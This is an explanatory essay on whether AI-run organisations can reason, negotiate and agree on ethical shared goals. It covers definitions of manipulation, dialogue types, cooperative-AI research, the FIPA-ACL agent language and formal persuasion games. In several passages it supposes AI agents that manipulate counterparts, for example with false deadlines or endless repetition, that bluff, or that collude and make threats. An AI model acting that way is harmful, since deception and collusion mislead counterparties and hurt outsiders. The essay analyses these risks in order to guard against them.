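# Can AI-run organisations persuade each other with reasons and agree on ethical shared goals, and in what language?

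## What the question asks, and the ideas needed to answer it

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal over several steps and can send messages and take actions. Most new ones run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and developers often combine several into a team in which one agent splits up the task, others search the web or write code, and another reviews the result. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, call such a team an "AI Organization" if its agents have different roles, communicate with one another and work towards a common goal. An AI organisation in the sense of a firm or a public body must also deal with outsiders as a single entity, as a company does when it signs a contract in its own name.

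AI-run organisations would share roads, power lines and customers, and would have to settle who gets what. The question is whether they could do so by giving each other reasons, and whether they could also adopt collective goals, meaning aims that several organisations take on together, dividing the work or the cost. A goal that suits the organisations may still hurt people who had no part in the talks, so it also matters whether the goal is ethical, a term that needs defining.

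Language matters because agents must give their reasons in a form that other agents can interpret. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, note that agents built on language models mostly talk in ordinary prose. Prose is flexible, but it brings back the ambiguity that earlier researchers designed formal agent languages to avoid.

### Inside one organisation, and between several

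Agents inside one organisation normally serve the same principal, the person or body they act for, while agents from two organisations serve different principals, whose interests may clash. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) draws a related distinction between "vertical" coordination, where an agent has to do what its principal wants, and "horizontal" coordination, among several principals whose preferences all count. Solving the vertical problem does not solve the horizontal one, because if two firms want different things, their agents will still conflict even if each is perfectly obedient. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about AI agents in general.

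Most of the evidence concerns teams inside one organisation, or single agents that each act for a person or a firm. Shen and colleagues studied cooperative teams because companies deploy them more often than competing agents, and they observe that most safety research is on individual models. Hammond and colleagues found that developers built and tested AI systems in isolation. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI and Governance* (2024) records concerns among researchers at a retreat that evaluations rarely considered interactions between AI systems, and that hardly anyone studied interactions between agents of unequal ability. Bădică and colleagues caution that many systems sold as "multi-agent" may lack real autonomy or much social interaction.

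So any conclusion about whole AI organisations dealing with each other is partly an extrapolation, and it could be wrong for ordinary reasons. For example, an agent that negotiates for a team may concede something that the rest of the team never learns about or has no instructions to honour. An experiment with one agent on each side cannot detect such failures.

### Two freight firms

To distinguish the ideas, suppose two freight firms, North and South, are both AI organisations, and each earns 40 a week without an agreement. They could agree on a shared depot schedule that allows 0, 10 or 30 night runs. Lorries at night disturb nearby residents. The table gives the weekly result of each choice, with the residents' loss measured against a week without an agreement.

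| Choice | North earns | South earns | Nearby residents lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Shared schedule, 0 night runs | 46 | 50 | 0 |
| Shared schedule, 10 night runs | 52 | 49 | 4 |
| Shared schedule, 30 night runs | 60 | 46 | 15 |

Both firms earn more under any of the schedules than they do alone, so both have a reason to agree. They disagree about which schedule to pick, because North does best with 30 night runs and South with none. The residents are outsiders, meaning that the agreement affects them but they are not parties to it. Measuring their lost sleep in the same unit as the firms' profit is crude, and a real dispute would probably start with the number assigned to it.

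### Persuasion and manipulation

Suppose North's agent tries to convince South's agent that night runs would shorten the queues at the depot gate. It sends three months of gate records. South's agent compares them with its own drivers' logs, challenges the figures for one week, gets a correction and accepts the rest. This is rational persuasion, which means changing another party's view with reasons and evidence that that party can examine, challenge and reject.

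Now suppose North's agent notices that South's agent makes concessions whenever a message includes a deadline, and so adds a false deadline to every offer. This is manipulation, which means changing another party's view or choice by deceiving it or by exploiting a weakness in how it decides.

The philosopher Douglas Walton gives a stricter definition of the good kind. Walton, in *How the Context of Dialogue of an Argument Influences Its Evaluation*, holds that *a* rationally persuades *b* to accept a claim *C* if and only if

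1. *b* does not accept *C* at the start,
2. *a* presents an argument for *C* with premises *P*₁ to *P*ₙ,
3. *b* accepts every one of those premises, and
4. the argument is valid by the standards that the two fixed when the dialogue opened.

The definition appeals largely because it is precise enough for a program to apply, but it requires the premises only to be accepted, not to be true. Suppose South's agent wrongly believes that a rival is about to lease the depot. North's agent could know the belief is false, build a valid argument on it, and still meet all four conditions. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard. The persuader must be transparent about its goals and offer relevant facts and trustworthy evidence, and it succeeds only if the evidence withstands the other side's scrutiny. The paper classes deception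 as a kind of manipulation, but treats coercion, which forcibly removes options, as separate from manipulation.

Philosophers disagree about where manipulation begins. In 2019, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defended the influential view that manipulation is hidden influence: the target is not consciously aware of it and could not easily become aware. This fits subliminal advertising and misdirection well. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) lists cases that fit poorly. Nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are hard to miss when someone tries them on you, yet most people call them manipulative. Defenders of the view can reply that the manipulator hides the *intention*, but a teenager who nags for a new phone doesn't hide that either. Joel Rudinow's 1978 definition covers such cases because it doesn't require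 secrecy. It counts influence as manipulation if the influencer uses deception or plays on a supposed weakness, but leaves open what the two have in common. Robert Noggle answers that both induce a mistake, either a faulty state of mind or a choice against one's own better judgement. Shlomo Cohen doubts that any set of necessary and sufficient conditions will work.

AI researchers have adopted the term "manipulation" along with the disagreement about whether it must be hidden. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) defines manipulation as hidden influence that exploits vulnerabilities, and *Persuasion and Safety in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) quotes a definition with the same two requirements. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) treats exploiting vulnerabilities in judgement as the core of manipulation, and secrecy as common but not essential.

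The weakness view seems the better choice for exchanges between AI agents. For example, North's agent might openly repeat one demand 400 times because South's agent tends to yield in long conversations. The hidden-influence test would require someone to decide what South's agent is consciously aware of, and nobody knows how to do that. An observer can apply the weakness test by comparing what the agent does after 400 repetitions with what its principal's instructions would have had it do. But if South's owners told the agent to settle quickly on almost any terms, it is obeying them when it yields early, and an observer who lacks the instructions might mistake this for a weakness.

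Akbulut and colleagues distinguish the harm manipulation does by subverting the target's reasoning (process harm) from the harm it may do by leaving the target worse off (outcome harm). In their experiments with 10,101 people, how often a model used manipulative moves did not consistently predict whether it changed anyone's mind. Counting suspicious messages is therefore a poor way to estimate damage, at least with human targets.

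### Persuasion, negotiation and deliberation

In 1995, Walton and Erik Krabbe classified argumentative conversations by how they start, what each participant wants, and what the conversation as a whole is for. Their types include inquiry, information-seeking and quarrelling, but three others matter most for organisations that have to reach agreement.

Persuasion starts from a conflict of opinions. Each side tries to win the other over, and the aim is to resolve or clarify the issue. North and South are in a persuasion dialogue when they argue about whether night runs shorten the queues. Negotiation starts from a conflict of interests. Each side tries to get what it most wants, and the aim is a settlement both can live with. North and South negotiate when they haggle over 10 night runs or 30. Deliberation starts from a practical choice the participants face together. They try to coordinate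 their goals and actions, and the aim is to decide on the best available course. The two firms deliberate when they ask how the depot ought to run, given everyone who depends on it.

The differences affect what a sensible agent reveals. Walton writes that participants in deliberation must be willing to share their preferences and information, and that the best proposal for the group may not be the best one for any single member. In persuasion, a party presents only the information that helps its case. An agent that deliberates with a partner who is negotiating can lose badly. If South's agent reports that its firm earns only 40 without a deal, North's agent knows how little it needs to offer. That figure, the no-agreement outcome, is important in bargaining theory.

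Real conversations shift from one type to another. In Walton's standard example, two agents deliberate about how to hang a picture. They work out that they need a hammer and a nail, then negotiate over who fetches which. This negotiation helps the deliberation. Other shifts ruin the original conversation, as when talks between a union and management turn into an exchange of insults. Two AI organisations therefore need some way to tell each other which type of conversation they are in and when they are leaving it.

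### What would make a shared goal ethical

Shen and colleagues, who tested a simulated AI consultancy, left defining ethical behaviour to experts in ethics and law, and used the AI developer's published rules of behaviour as a minimum standard. Such rules can exclude fraud or discrimination, but they are less useful for choosing between 10 night runs and 30, where reasonable people could differ. "Ethical" can mean at least three things here.

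"Ethical" may describe the procedure. A goal is then ethical if the parties reached it fairly, meaning that each could speak and object, and nobody lied or used threats. The weakness is that the parties may not include everyone the goal affects. North and South could treat each other impeccably and still settle on 30 night runs because no one spoke for the residents.

It may instead describe the effects on everyone. This is close to what Dafoe and colleagues call the planner perspective, which focuses on some notion of social welfare across a whole population. The residents now count automatically. But "good for everyone" could mean the largest total benefit or that nobody ends up worse off, and the 10-run schedule may meet one standard and fail the other. A regulator could also impose the best schedule without any talks, which would satisfy this meaning but make the agents' reasoning irrelevant.

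A goal may instead count as ethical because the humans concerned endorse it. These obviously include the principals, whose preferences horizontal coordination is supposed to respect. But if only the two firms' owners have a say, their endorsement means little more than that they agreed to the deal. Requiring the residents' endorsement too sets a much higher standard, and it then matters whether they understood the schedule and whether anyone manipulated them into approving it.

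A claim that some AI agents "agreed on an ethical goal" could be true under one of these readings and false under the other two.

### Research on cooperation between AI systems

The field that studies these problems is called cooperative AI. Dafoe and colleagues define it as research that helps individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. They argue that opportunities to do this are everywhere. Even the simplest games, with two players and two options each, have 144 distinct patterns of ranked preferences, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Dafoe and colleagues use small games to illustrate the four capabilities agents need to act on that common interest.

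The first is understanding. For example, two researchers might be choosing a problem to work on. One is happy with either topic as long as they collaborate, but the other strictly prefers topic C. If the first researcher doesn't know this, she may pick the wrong topic, leaving both worse off.

Communication helps when understanding the game is not enough to make players cooperate. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters who go after a stag together get 1 each, a hunter who tries it alone loses 1.2, and hunting hare yields 0 whatever the other does. Both may know this and still hunt hare to be safe. Talking works here because their interests align. If one announces "stag" and the other believes it, the listener's best reply is to hunt stag too, so the speaker also does best by hunting stag.

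They line up less well in Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 1. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0.5 and the other gets 1.5. If neither swerves, they crash and both get 0. Each driver would like to announce "I'm going straight", and each has a motive to disbelieve the other or pretend not to hear. Dafoe and colleagues introduce commitment here: if one driver can make it credible that she will not swerve, the other's best reply is to swerve. North and South look more like the drivers than the hunters, because each would accept its worst schedule rather than have no deal, but would prefer the other to give way.

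Institutions, the fourth capability, are rules that change the game the players face. In a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. If the game is repeated indefinitely, a simple rule, such as cooperating first and then copying the other's last move, can sustain cooperation. Courts, regulators and reputation systems help sustain cooperation among human firms. Dafoe and colleagues cite a conjecture by the political scientist James Fearon that designing institutions is the harder and more important part of the problem.

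Hammond and colleagues study miscoordination, in which agents with the same objective fail to achieve it. They trained one language model on American driving conventions, where drivers pull right for an ambulance, and another on Indian conventions, where they pull left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. These were GPT-3.5 models, which are weak by present standards, but the pair failed because their conventions clashed, and more capable models could fail the same way if they had no chance to declare their conventions.

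Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" for any outcome in a situation of mixed motives where some party could have gained without another losing. It need not involve hostility. If North and South talk politely for a month and sign nothing, that is conflict, because every schedule in the table would have paid both of them more. Collusion is cooperation where we want competition, for example if the two firms used their depot talks to fix freight prices. Hammond and colleagues expect better communication and reasoning to reduce miscoordination. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, which may get worse as agents grow more capable, because these problems come from the agents' goals.

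A deal for 30 night runs, honestly argued and faithfully kept, doesn't fit easily under any of these headings. The firms have cooperated in a setting where we would generally want them to. Dafoe and colleagues do list exclusion as a downside of cooperative skill, because parties who get better at working together can also get better at leaving others out.

### Four tests

Four questions apply to any exchange between AI agents, whether in a formal dialogue, a board game or a market trial.

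1. Did the parties give reasons and answer each other's? One of Walton and Krabbe's formal systems makes this an explicit rule: when one party challenges an assertion, the other must offer at least one argument for it in the next move. The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford have asked why every single claim should carry that burden, given that a speaker who ignores a challenge simply risks failing to persuade. Walton replies that the rule earns its keep when a third party is judging. For AI organisations the third party might be an owner or a regulator reading the transcript afterwards.

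2. Could the parties check each other's claims? North's agent may state that anything below 30 night runs would ruin the firm. Where interests conflict, Dafoe and colleagues note, the informed side's word is not enough, and the other side has to look for signals too costly to fake. Shared records or an outside auditor might do the same job.

3. Did promises bind? A contract can hold a party to its word, and so can a physical constraint, money already spent, or a reputation it cannot afford to lose. Binding power has a bad side, because an agent that can commit itself to a promise can also commit itself to a threat. Hammond and colleagues list extortion and mistaken commitments among the risks.

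4. Did outsiders' interests count? An exchange can pass the other tests and still end with lorries under bedroom windows at three in the morning. The residents might take part in the talks, their loss might enter the agents' calculations, or the firms' owners might forbid schedules that cost the neighbours more than a set amount. A polite mention of the community in the final agreement is weak evidence of any of these. What matters is whether the residents' loss of 4 or 15 could have changed the schedule that the agents chose.

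## The first agent languages: KQML and FIPA-ACL

Computer scientists began designing common languages for software agents around 1990. They started from speech act theory, a branch of the philosophy of language that J. L. Austin founded and John Searle made more systematic. The theory holds that people do things by speaking. Someone who says "I promise to come to the seminar" has made a promise, and a registrar who says "I pronounce you man and wife" marries the couple, provided she has the authority. Searle distinguished an utterance's content from its force, which is the kind of act the speaker performs. "The depot opens at night" and "Does the depot open at night?" have the same content but different force. Austin also distinguished what a speaker does *in* saying something, such as asking, from what she brings about *by* saying it, such as getting an answer. Speakers have much less control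 over the second, which became a lasting problem for agent languages.

### From speech acts to message formats

The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) came out of an early-1990s effort by the US defence research agency DARPA to let large knowledge bases share their contents. A KQML message begins with a performative, a word that marks what kind of act the message is, and has a separate field for the content. For example, `(tell :sender A :receiver B :content "raining")` is a complete message. Other performatives are for asking questions, subscribing to updates or looking for an agent that offers a service. The designers treated every agent as if it had a store of knowledge, whether or not its program contained one. Telling meant reporting something from the agent's own store, and asking meant trying to get something from another agent's.

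KQML was meant to let agents from different makers communicate, but its performatives had only informal definitions. Projects interpreted them differently and developed their own dialects, so the agents often couldn't understand each other.

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) tried to prevent this by defining each performative in formal logic. FIPA was a Swiss non-profit founded in 1996, and its members included IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Sun. Its agent communication language, FIPA-ACL, drew heavily on ARCOL, a France Télécom language that the *Response to FIPA Call For Proposals* proposed as a standard. ARCOL was originally designed to let a computer system talk with a user it was supposed to help. Such a system has little reason to deceive its user, and FIPA's definitions inherited the assumption that the speaker is honest.

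Suppose South's agent has asked whether night runs shorten the queue at the depot gate. North's agent could answer in FIPA-ACL like this:

```
(inform
  :sender (agent-identifier :name north)
  :receiver (set (agent-identifier :name south))
  :content "((shortens night-runs gate-queue))"
  :language fipa-sl
  :ontology shared-depot
  :protocol fipa-query
  :conversation-id south-0017)
```

FIPA (2002), in its *ACL Message Structure Specification*, gives each field a purpose.

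| Field | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Performative (`inform`) | The kind of act. This is the only compulsory field. |
| Sender and receiver | The agent performing the act, and the agent or agents it addresses. |
| Content | The statement itself, which the receiver has to interpret. |
| Language | The notation of the content, here FIPA's own logical language, SL. |
| Ontology | The vocabulary that gives the symbols in the content their meaning. |
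| Protocol | The pattern of messages this one belongs to, here a question and its answer. |
| Conversation identifier | A label that separates this exchange from others going on at the same time. |

A deal can depend on the ontology, which is easy to overlook. If North counts any lorry trip after 10 p.m. as a night run and South starts counting at midnight, the two firms could sincerely agree to 10 night runs and expect different schedules.

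### What "inform" means

In its *Communicative Act Library Specification*, FIPA (2002) gives each act preconditions, which must hold before an agent may perform it, and a "rational effect", which is what the sender hopes to achieve. When agent *i* informs agent *j* of a statement φ, these are:

- Preconditions: Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ)
- Rational effect: Bⱼφ

Let *i* be North, *j* be South and φ the claim that night runs shorten the queue. Bᵢφ means that North believes the claim. Bifⱼφ means that South believes either the claim or its denial. Uifⱼφ means that South thinks one of the two is more likely but doesn't quite believe it. The symbol ¬ means "not". Because it stands in front of North's belief, North doesn't have to find out what South thinks, and only has to lack the belief that South already has a view. The rational effect is that South comes to believe the claim.

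FIPA has other acts for a receiver who already has a view. If North thinks South leans towards the claim, it should use `confirm`. If it thinks South believes or suspects the opposite, it should `disconfirm` the opposite. But if North thinks South already believes the claim, none of the three acts is allowed. People like to end a negotiation by repeating the terms, as in "So that's 10 night runs, starting in May." North couldn't send that as an `inform`, because it believes South already knows. Yet the repetition is useful, since it gives both firms the same record of what they settled.

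Under two general FIPA rules, an agent that observes an `inform` should believe that the sender intends the rational effect, and it may also believe that the preconditions held. South may therefore conclude that North believes the claim. FIPA says that whether South believes it too depends on its trust in North's sincerity and reliability. Kibble, in *Communication Breakdown?*, finds this too loose because South should also consider any independent evidence it has. North might be sincere and usually reliable but still wrong about the queue, so a receiver that considers only how far to trust the sender isn't being rationally persuaded.

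FIPA defined many of its other acts in terms of `inform`, so a promise only reports the sender's current state of mind. When North sends `agree`, it formally informs South that it intends to do something once a given condition holds. When it sends `propose`, it informs South that it will form such an intention if South wants it to.

### Lying, checking and asking why

The definition of `inform` assumes that the sender is sincere. FIPA acknowledged in a footnote that an agent might not want to be, for instance to protect confidential information, and put such cases outside the scope of the standard. That is a large exclusion for organisations that bargain, because it covers any bluff, such as North's claim that fewer than 30 night runs would ruin it. In *Research Directions in Agent Communication* (Chopra, Artikis and colleagues, 2013), in which nine researchers take stock of the field, Andrew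 Jones and Alexander Artikis argue that any acceptable agent language should cover competition and deceit as well as cooperation.

There are two decent replies. The first is that confidentiality doesn't require lying, because FIPA lets an agent answer a question with `refuse`. This protects less than it seems to, because if North refuses only when the honest answer would hurt it, South can work out the answer. The second is that the definition can be read as a rule for correct use. People break the rule against lying all the time without changing what "it is raining" means. But such a rule is only much use between rivals if someone can tell when a party has broken it.

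Suppose South accuses North of lying about the queue and takes the matter to an arbitrator. She can read North's message, but she would also have to establish what North believed when it sent it. One agent's program might contain a list labelled "beliefs". Another might have no such list and just act as if night runs shorten queues. FIPA deliberately allowed both designs, and it admitted that it had no solution to conformance testing, the problem of showing that a given agent follows the formal definitions. Wooldridge (2000), in *Semantic issues in the verification of agent communication languages*, wrote that a solution must let an independent observer determine whether an agent conforms. Singh (1999), in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, concluded that definitions based on belief don't suit most systems of independent, differently designed agents, because there is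 no uniform way to determine what such agents believe.

Some researchers tried to make beliefs checkable. Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, designed a language for which checking conformance is realistic, and showed that a simple example system passes. The check requires the agent's program, which a competing firm is unlikely to hand over, but it might work if both firms trusted the same auditor. Vieira, Moreira and colleagues, in *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication*, worked within a single agent-oriented programming language, where a designer can specify what counts as a belief. That helps only if everyone uses the language. Agents built on language models make the problem harder, since they have no list of beliefs to inspect and their statements about what they believe also need checking.

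The third objection is that none of the 22 acts in FIPA's library lets an agent ask "why?" or offer an argument. South can ask whether night runs shorten the queue, state that they don't, or use `query-ref` to request the gate records. But the standard has no way to mark those records as grounds for North's claim, and it doesn't require North to defend the claim once South has doubted it.

Some FIPA acts do carry reasons. An agent that sends `refuse` or `reject-proposal` includes one, such as "price too high". But these reasons may explain little. The sender of a `refuse` may give the logical constant "true" as its reason, which explains nothing. The formal definition of `reject-proposal` requires only that the sender believed the stated reason at the time, and FIPA concedes that this doesn't establish that the reason caused the rejection. Two firms could also build their own "why?" by adding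 a term such as "reason-for" to their ontology and querying it, but they would have to agree privately on what counts as a reason and when a party must give one. Later dialogue systems supplied such rules, with explicit moves for "why" and "since".

### Defining messages by public commitments

The main repair was to define messages by what agents owe each other instead of by what they think. Chopra and colleagues describe a commitment as a relation with four parts, in which a debtor commits to a creditor to bring about some result if some condition holds. In a shop, an offer commits the merchant to deliver the goods if the customer pays. In the depot talks, North (the debtor) might commit to South (the creditor) to keep to 10 night runs if South opens its loading bays to North's lorries. North's private intentions would not change what it owes, just as the winning bidder at an auction owes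 the price even if she only meant to push it up.

The nine researchers started comparing positions in 2009. By 2013 they agreed that FIPA's definitions were unsuitable for open settings, where independently built agents meet and nobody can inspect the others' code. They also agreed that commitment was an important concept for replacing those definitions.

The repair largely solves the checking problem for promises about visible actions. The arbitrator reads the messages to see what North promised, then checks the gate counter. If the counter shows an eleventh lorry, the arbitrator can tell that North has broken its commitment without inspecting North's program.

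Claims about facts are harder. According to Kibble, Singh attaches three public claims to every message: that the content is true, that the sender is sincere, and that the sender is justified in sending it. Sincerity still depends on a private belief, but the arbitrator can often leave it aside and examine whether the content is true. If North says that fewer than 30 night runs would ruin it, she can ask for its accounts instead of trying to work out what it believes. This is real progress because auditors can check accounts, although nothing in the language makes North disclose them.

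Two organisations can even disagree about whether a commitment exists. Suppose North offers 10 night runs, then withdraws the offer while South's acceptance is on its way. South then records a deal that North does not. Amit Chopra, who led the 2013 paper, notes that messages between real systems do cross like this. He and Singh worked out rules for commitments that are meant to keep the two records compatible.

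Frank Dignum, another of the nine, argues that commitments only move the difficulty. An observer can determine what North owes, but can't tell from the theory what North will do about it. Dignum suggests that an institution might have to regulate behaviour according to commitments, and that the agents would have to know about it and accept it. He is right that recording commitments doesn't enforce them. But an institution can only penalise breaches it can identify, and commitments make breaches much easier to identify than beliefs do.

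AI organisations also face the problem of who can create the commitment. Nicoletta Fornara and Marco Colombetti, also in the 2013 paper, stress that some acts require institutional power. For example, only the auctioneer can open the auction. If North's negotiating agent promises 10 night runs without authority to bind the firm, the promise is worthless, even if South has a clear record of it. Fornara and Colombetti list group agreements and collective communicative acts among the problems still open, and a collective goal adopted by several AI organisations would involve both.

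### An autonomous receiver

Commitments don't explain why the receiver of a message should change its mind. Kibble traces this problem back to early work on planning. In 1979 Philip Cohen and Raymond Perrault noticed that Searle's conditions for speech acts resemble the conditions that planning programs use for physical actions, such as what must be true before a robot opens a door and what will be true afterwards. Informing someone seems to fit the same pattern, except that the hearer can decide whether to accept what it is told. Cohen and Perrault avoided this problem by assuming that the parties cooperate completely, so that a request is enough to make the hearer want to comply.

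Michael Wooldridge later described the difficulty as a paradox. If an agent has complete control over its own mental state, nothing anyone tells it can change that state. A speaker can at most convince the agent that the speaker believes the claim. Kibble points out that this doesn't resolve the paradox, because forming a belief about the speaker also changes the agent's mental state.

The paradox depends on a strange idea of autonomy, since an agent that no evidence could move would be stubborn and of little use to its principal. South can keep full control over its beliefs and still revise them when the gate records are good, if it has decided to follow good evidence. It needs a way to question the claim before accepting it. Kibble's own discussion leads in this direction, drawing on the philosophers Jürgen Habermas and Robert Brandom, for whom asserting something means taking responsibility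 for defending it if challenged. Singh's commitment-based language, the proposed repair, makes speakers answerable for what they say, but Kibble finds that it too lacks any move for challenging or justifying a claim.

Kibble concludes that all the systems he examined rely on something outside the language to make communication succeed, such as norms of sincerity and cooperation or a compulsory protocol. FIPA itself warned developers that using the formal meanings without a protocol would be "an extremely ambitious undertaking", which supports his conclusion. With a protocol, an agent that receives a question need only decide which of a few permitted replies fits its situation.

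### Why the standards faded

Several software platforms adopted FIPA-ACL, including the Java toolkit JADE, but FIPA never got the commercial support it had hoped for. Its Swiss organisation dissolved in 2005, and a standards committee of the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, replaced it.

There were probably several causes. One was that the standard couldn't guarantee interoperability, the ability of agents from different organisations to work together, which Wooldridge had suggested in 1999 was perhaps the biggest obstacle to industrial use. Without a conformance test, two products could both be sold as using FIPA-ACL and still interpret its messages differently. Reasoning about beliefs and intentions also took a lot of computation, and Kibble cites Stefan Poslad's warning that it could become computationally intractable. In practice developers could leave it out. The *Jade Semantics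 Add-on Programmer's guide* notes that JADE itself didn't explicitly take the formal meanings into account. An agent running on plain JADE could therefore send an `inform` without having anything resembling a belief in its content.

Dignum's contribution to the 2013 paper suggests a more basic cause. Two companies that already know each other can fix the format and order of their messages in advance, so they need very little shared theory of meaning. The extra machinery is worth the effort only when agents have to deal with strangers or changing conditions. Few businesses in 2002 were likely to let software negotiate with strangers, so most of them wouldn't have used the added flexibility. AI organisations that look for their own partners would need it much more.

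AI-run organisations might not need a single universal language. Singh argues in the same paper that researchers should give up on a general-purpose one, because the meaning of a message depends on the community using it. He proposes that each community write its own standards, using a rigorous common method. Freight firms and hospitals could then define their commitments differently, but agents that work across both would need reliable translation.

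### The four tests

None of this work reports a trial between whole AI organisations, so the early languages have to be judged on their specifications. On that basis, they handle reasons poorly. North can assert that night runs help, South can decline to believe it, and the conversation can end there without either firm breaking the rules. The languages are a little better for checking claims. FIPA's conversation identifiers let agents search past exchanges, so South could show that North claimed one thing in March and the opposite in May. That contradiction would be evidence against North even if nobody learned what North believed.

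FIPA's promises bind very weakly. An agent that accepts a `request-when`, an instruction to act once some condition becomes true, takes on what the standard calls a commitment. But if it later decides that it can no longer honour this commitment, it only has to send a `refuse` message. South would at least get a warning before the extra lorries arrived. Under commitment-based definitions, the same message would be recorded as a breach, which a court or a reputation system could act on.

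The residents near the depot have no place in FIPA's definitions, which deal with the beliefs and intentions of senders and receivers. Poslad, whom Kibble quotes, criticised this family of models for leaving out third parties and social constraints on an exchange. Commitments could include the residents, because the creditor doesn't have to be the other firm. Chopra treats regulations as largely commitments from organisations to governing bodies. North and South could each commit to the local council to make no more than 10 night runs, and any deal between them for 30 would then break an existing commitment. The language can record such a limit, but the council would first have to obtain it.

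## Persuasion as a rule-governed dialogue

FIPA-ACL gave agents no way to ask "why?", though philosophers had been working out rules for that question since Charles Hamblin's studies of 1970 and 1971. These philosophers treated an argument as a game whose rules fix which moves a player may make at each point, how each move changes the player's public position, and who has won. In the early 1990s computer scientists began using these games to model legal disputes, build tutoring programs and let software agents argue. Prakken (2006) surveyed the results in *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* and put them into a common form, which researchers have since used to run debates between language models.

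### Six moves and a public record

Most games in the survey use some version of six moves. In the table, *p* stands for any statement and *S* for a set of reasons.

| Move | What the speaker does | Usual replies | Change to the speaker's commitment store |
|---|---|---|---|
| claim *p* | Asserts *p* | why *p*, claim not-*p*, concede *p* | Adds *p* |
| why *p* | Challenges *p* and asks for reasons | *p* since *S*, retract *p* | None |
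| *p* since *S* | Gives the reasons *S* for *p* | why or concede, for any reason in *S* | Adds the reasons, and in some games *p* as well |
| concede *p* | Admits *p* | None | Adds *p* |
| retract *p* | Withdraws *p* | None | Removes *p* |
| question *p* | Asks for the other player's view on *p* | claim *p*, claim not-*p*, retract *p* | None |

Some games let a player postpone her answer to a "why" or ignore a challenge that no longer matters.

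Each player has a commitment store, a public record of what that player has asserted or conceded. It is separate from what the player believes. Prakken gives the example of an accused man who defends his innocence in court while knowing he is guilty. An arbitrator can update both players' stores from the messages alone, but she could not do the same for the beliefs FIPA uses.

The games differ in the commitments they give a player. Walton and Krabbe distinguish assertions from concessions, and a player has to defend only the assertions. In a 1979 game by Mackenzie, a claim also commits the listener until she challenges it. This is a fair version of "silence means consent" between people, but an AI agent could send ten thousand claims and wait for the other side to leave one unchallenged. Commitment stores are still in use. *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative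 Recommendations* (2025) gives each expert a store and keeps another for what the group has agreed. Organisations with a collective goal would probably want a group store too, because the same sentence can be in each organisation's store without their having agreed on it.

Some designers wanted the rules to make the players rational as well. In a family of games from Toulouse and Liverpool, a "careful" agent may claim something only if it can build an argument for it and cannot build a stronger one against it. Nobody can tell whether an agent obeys this rule without inspecting what it knows, so the earlier problem of checking compliance returns. The rule can also stifle debate. Prakken used one of these games to play out an everyday argument about whether a car is safe. He did this twice, with different assumptions about how careful the players were. Both runs ended without agreement, and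 in each only one player got to develop an argument.

In what Prakken calls pure persuasion, the game ends as soon as the opponent concedes the main claim or the proponent retracts it. In other games, a third party decides the outcome, as when a judge convicts a suspect who still maintains his innocence.

### Which arguments survive

These rules determine who gave in, but players sometimes give in to bad arguments. Prakken's *Historical Overview of Formal Argumentation* therefore separates the study of dialogue from the study of inference, which covers what conclusions follow from incomplete or conflicting information. Dung's *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995) gives an influential account of inference.

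Dung ignores the content of arguments and records only which ones attack which. A set of arguments *S* defends an argument *A* if, for every argument that attacks *A*, something in *S* attacks it back. Let F(*S*) be all the arguments that *S* defends. F(∅), where ∅ is the empty set, contains just the arguments that nothing attacks. Applying F again adds the arguments that these defend, and so on. With finitely many arguments, the process stops at the smallest set for which F(*S*) = *S*, called the grounded extension. Accepting only the arguments in this set is cautious because the defence of each one must go back to something that nothing attacks.

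Suppose North claims that 30 night runs are quiet enough for the residents. South asks why, and North cites a low reading from a noise meter in a bedroom beside the depot, taken on a trial night with 30 runs. South accepts the reading but objects that the windows were shut, so it shows little. North produces the meter's log, which records that they were open. The 2006 table of usual replies leaves out direct counterarguments like South's objection, but Prakken's own game includes them (*Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation*, 2005). It also commits a player to the conclusion of each argument as well as its reasons.

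*A* is North's argument from the reading, *B* is South's objection about the windows, and *C* is North's argument from the log. *B* attacks *A*, and *C* attacks *B*.

| Move | North's store | South's store | Surviving arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. North: claim "quiet enough" | quiet enough | empty | none made yet |
| 2. South: why "quiet enough" | unchanged | empty | none made yet |
| 3. North: "quiet enough" since "reading low" (*A*) | adds: reading low | empty | *A* |
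| 4. South: concede "reading low" | unchanged | reading low | *A* |
| 5. South: "reading shows little" since "windows shut" (*B*) | unchanged | adds: windows shut, reading shows little | *B* |
| 6. North: "windows open" since "log says open" (*C*) | adds: log says open, windows open | unchanged | *A*, *C* |
| 7. South: concede "quiet enough" | unchanged | adds: quiet enough | *A*, *C* |

After move 6 nothing attacks *C*, so F(∅) = {*C*}. *C* defends *A* by attacking *B*, so F({*C*}) = {*A*, *C*}, and applying F again adds nothing. North's first argument is accepted again because its attacker has been defeated. South's concession at move 7 ends the game but, slightly oddly, leaves "windows shut" in South's store, because only a retraction removes anything.

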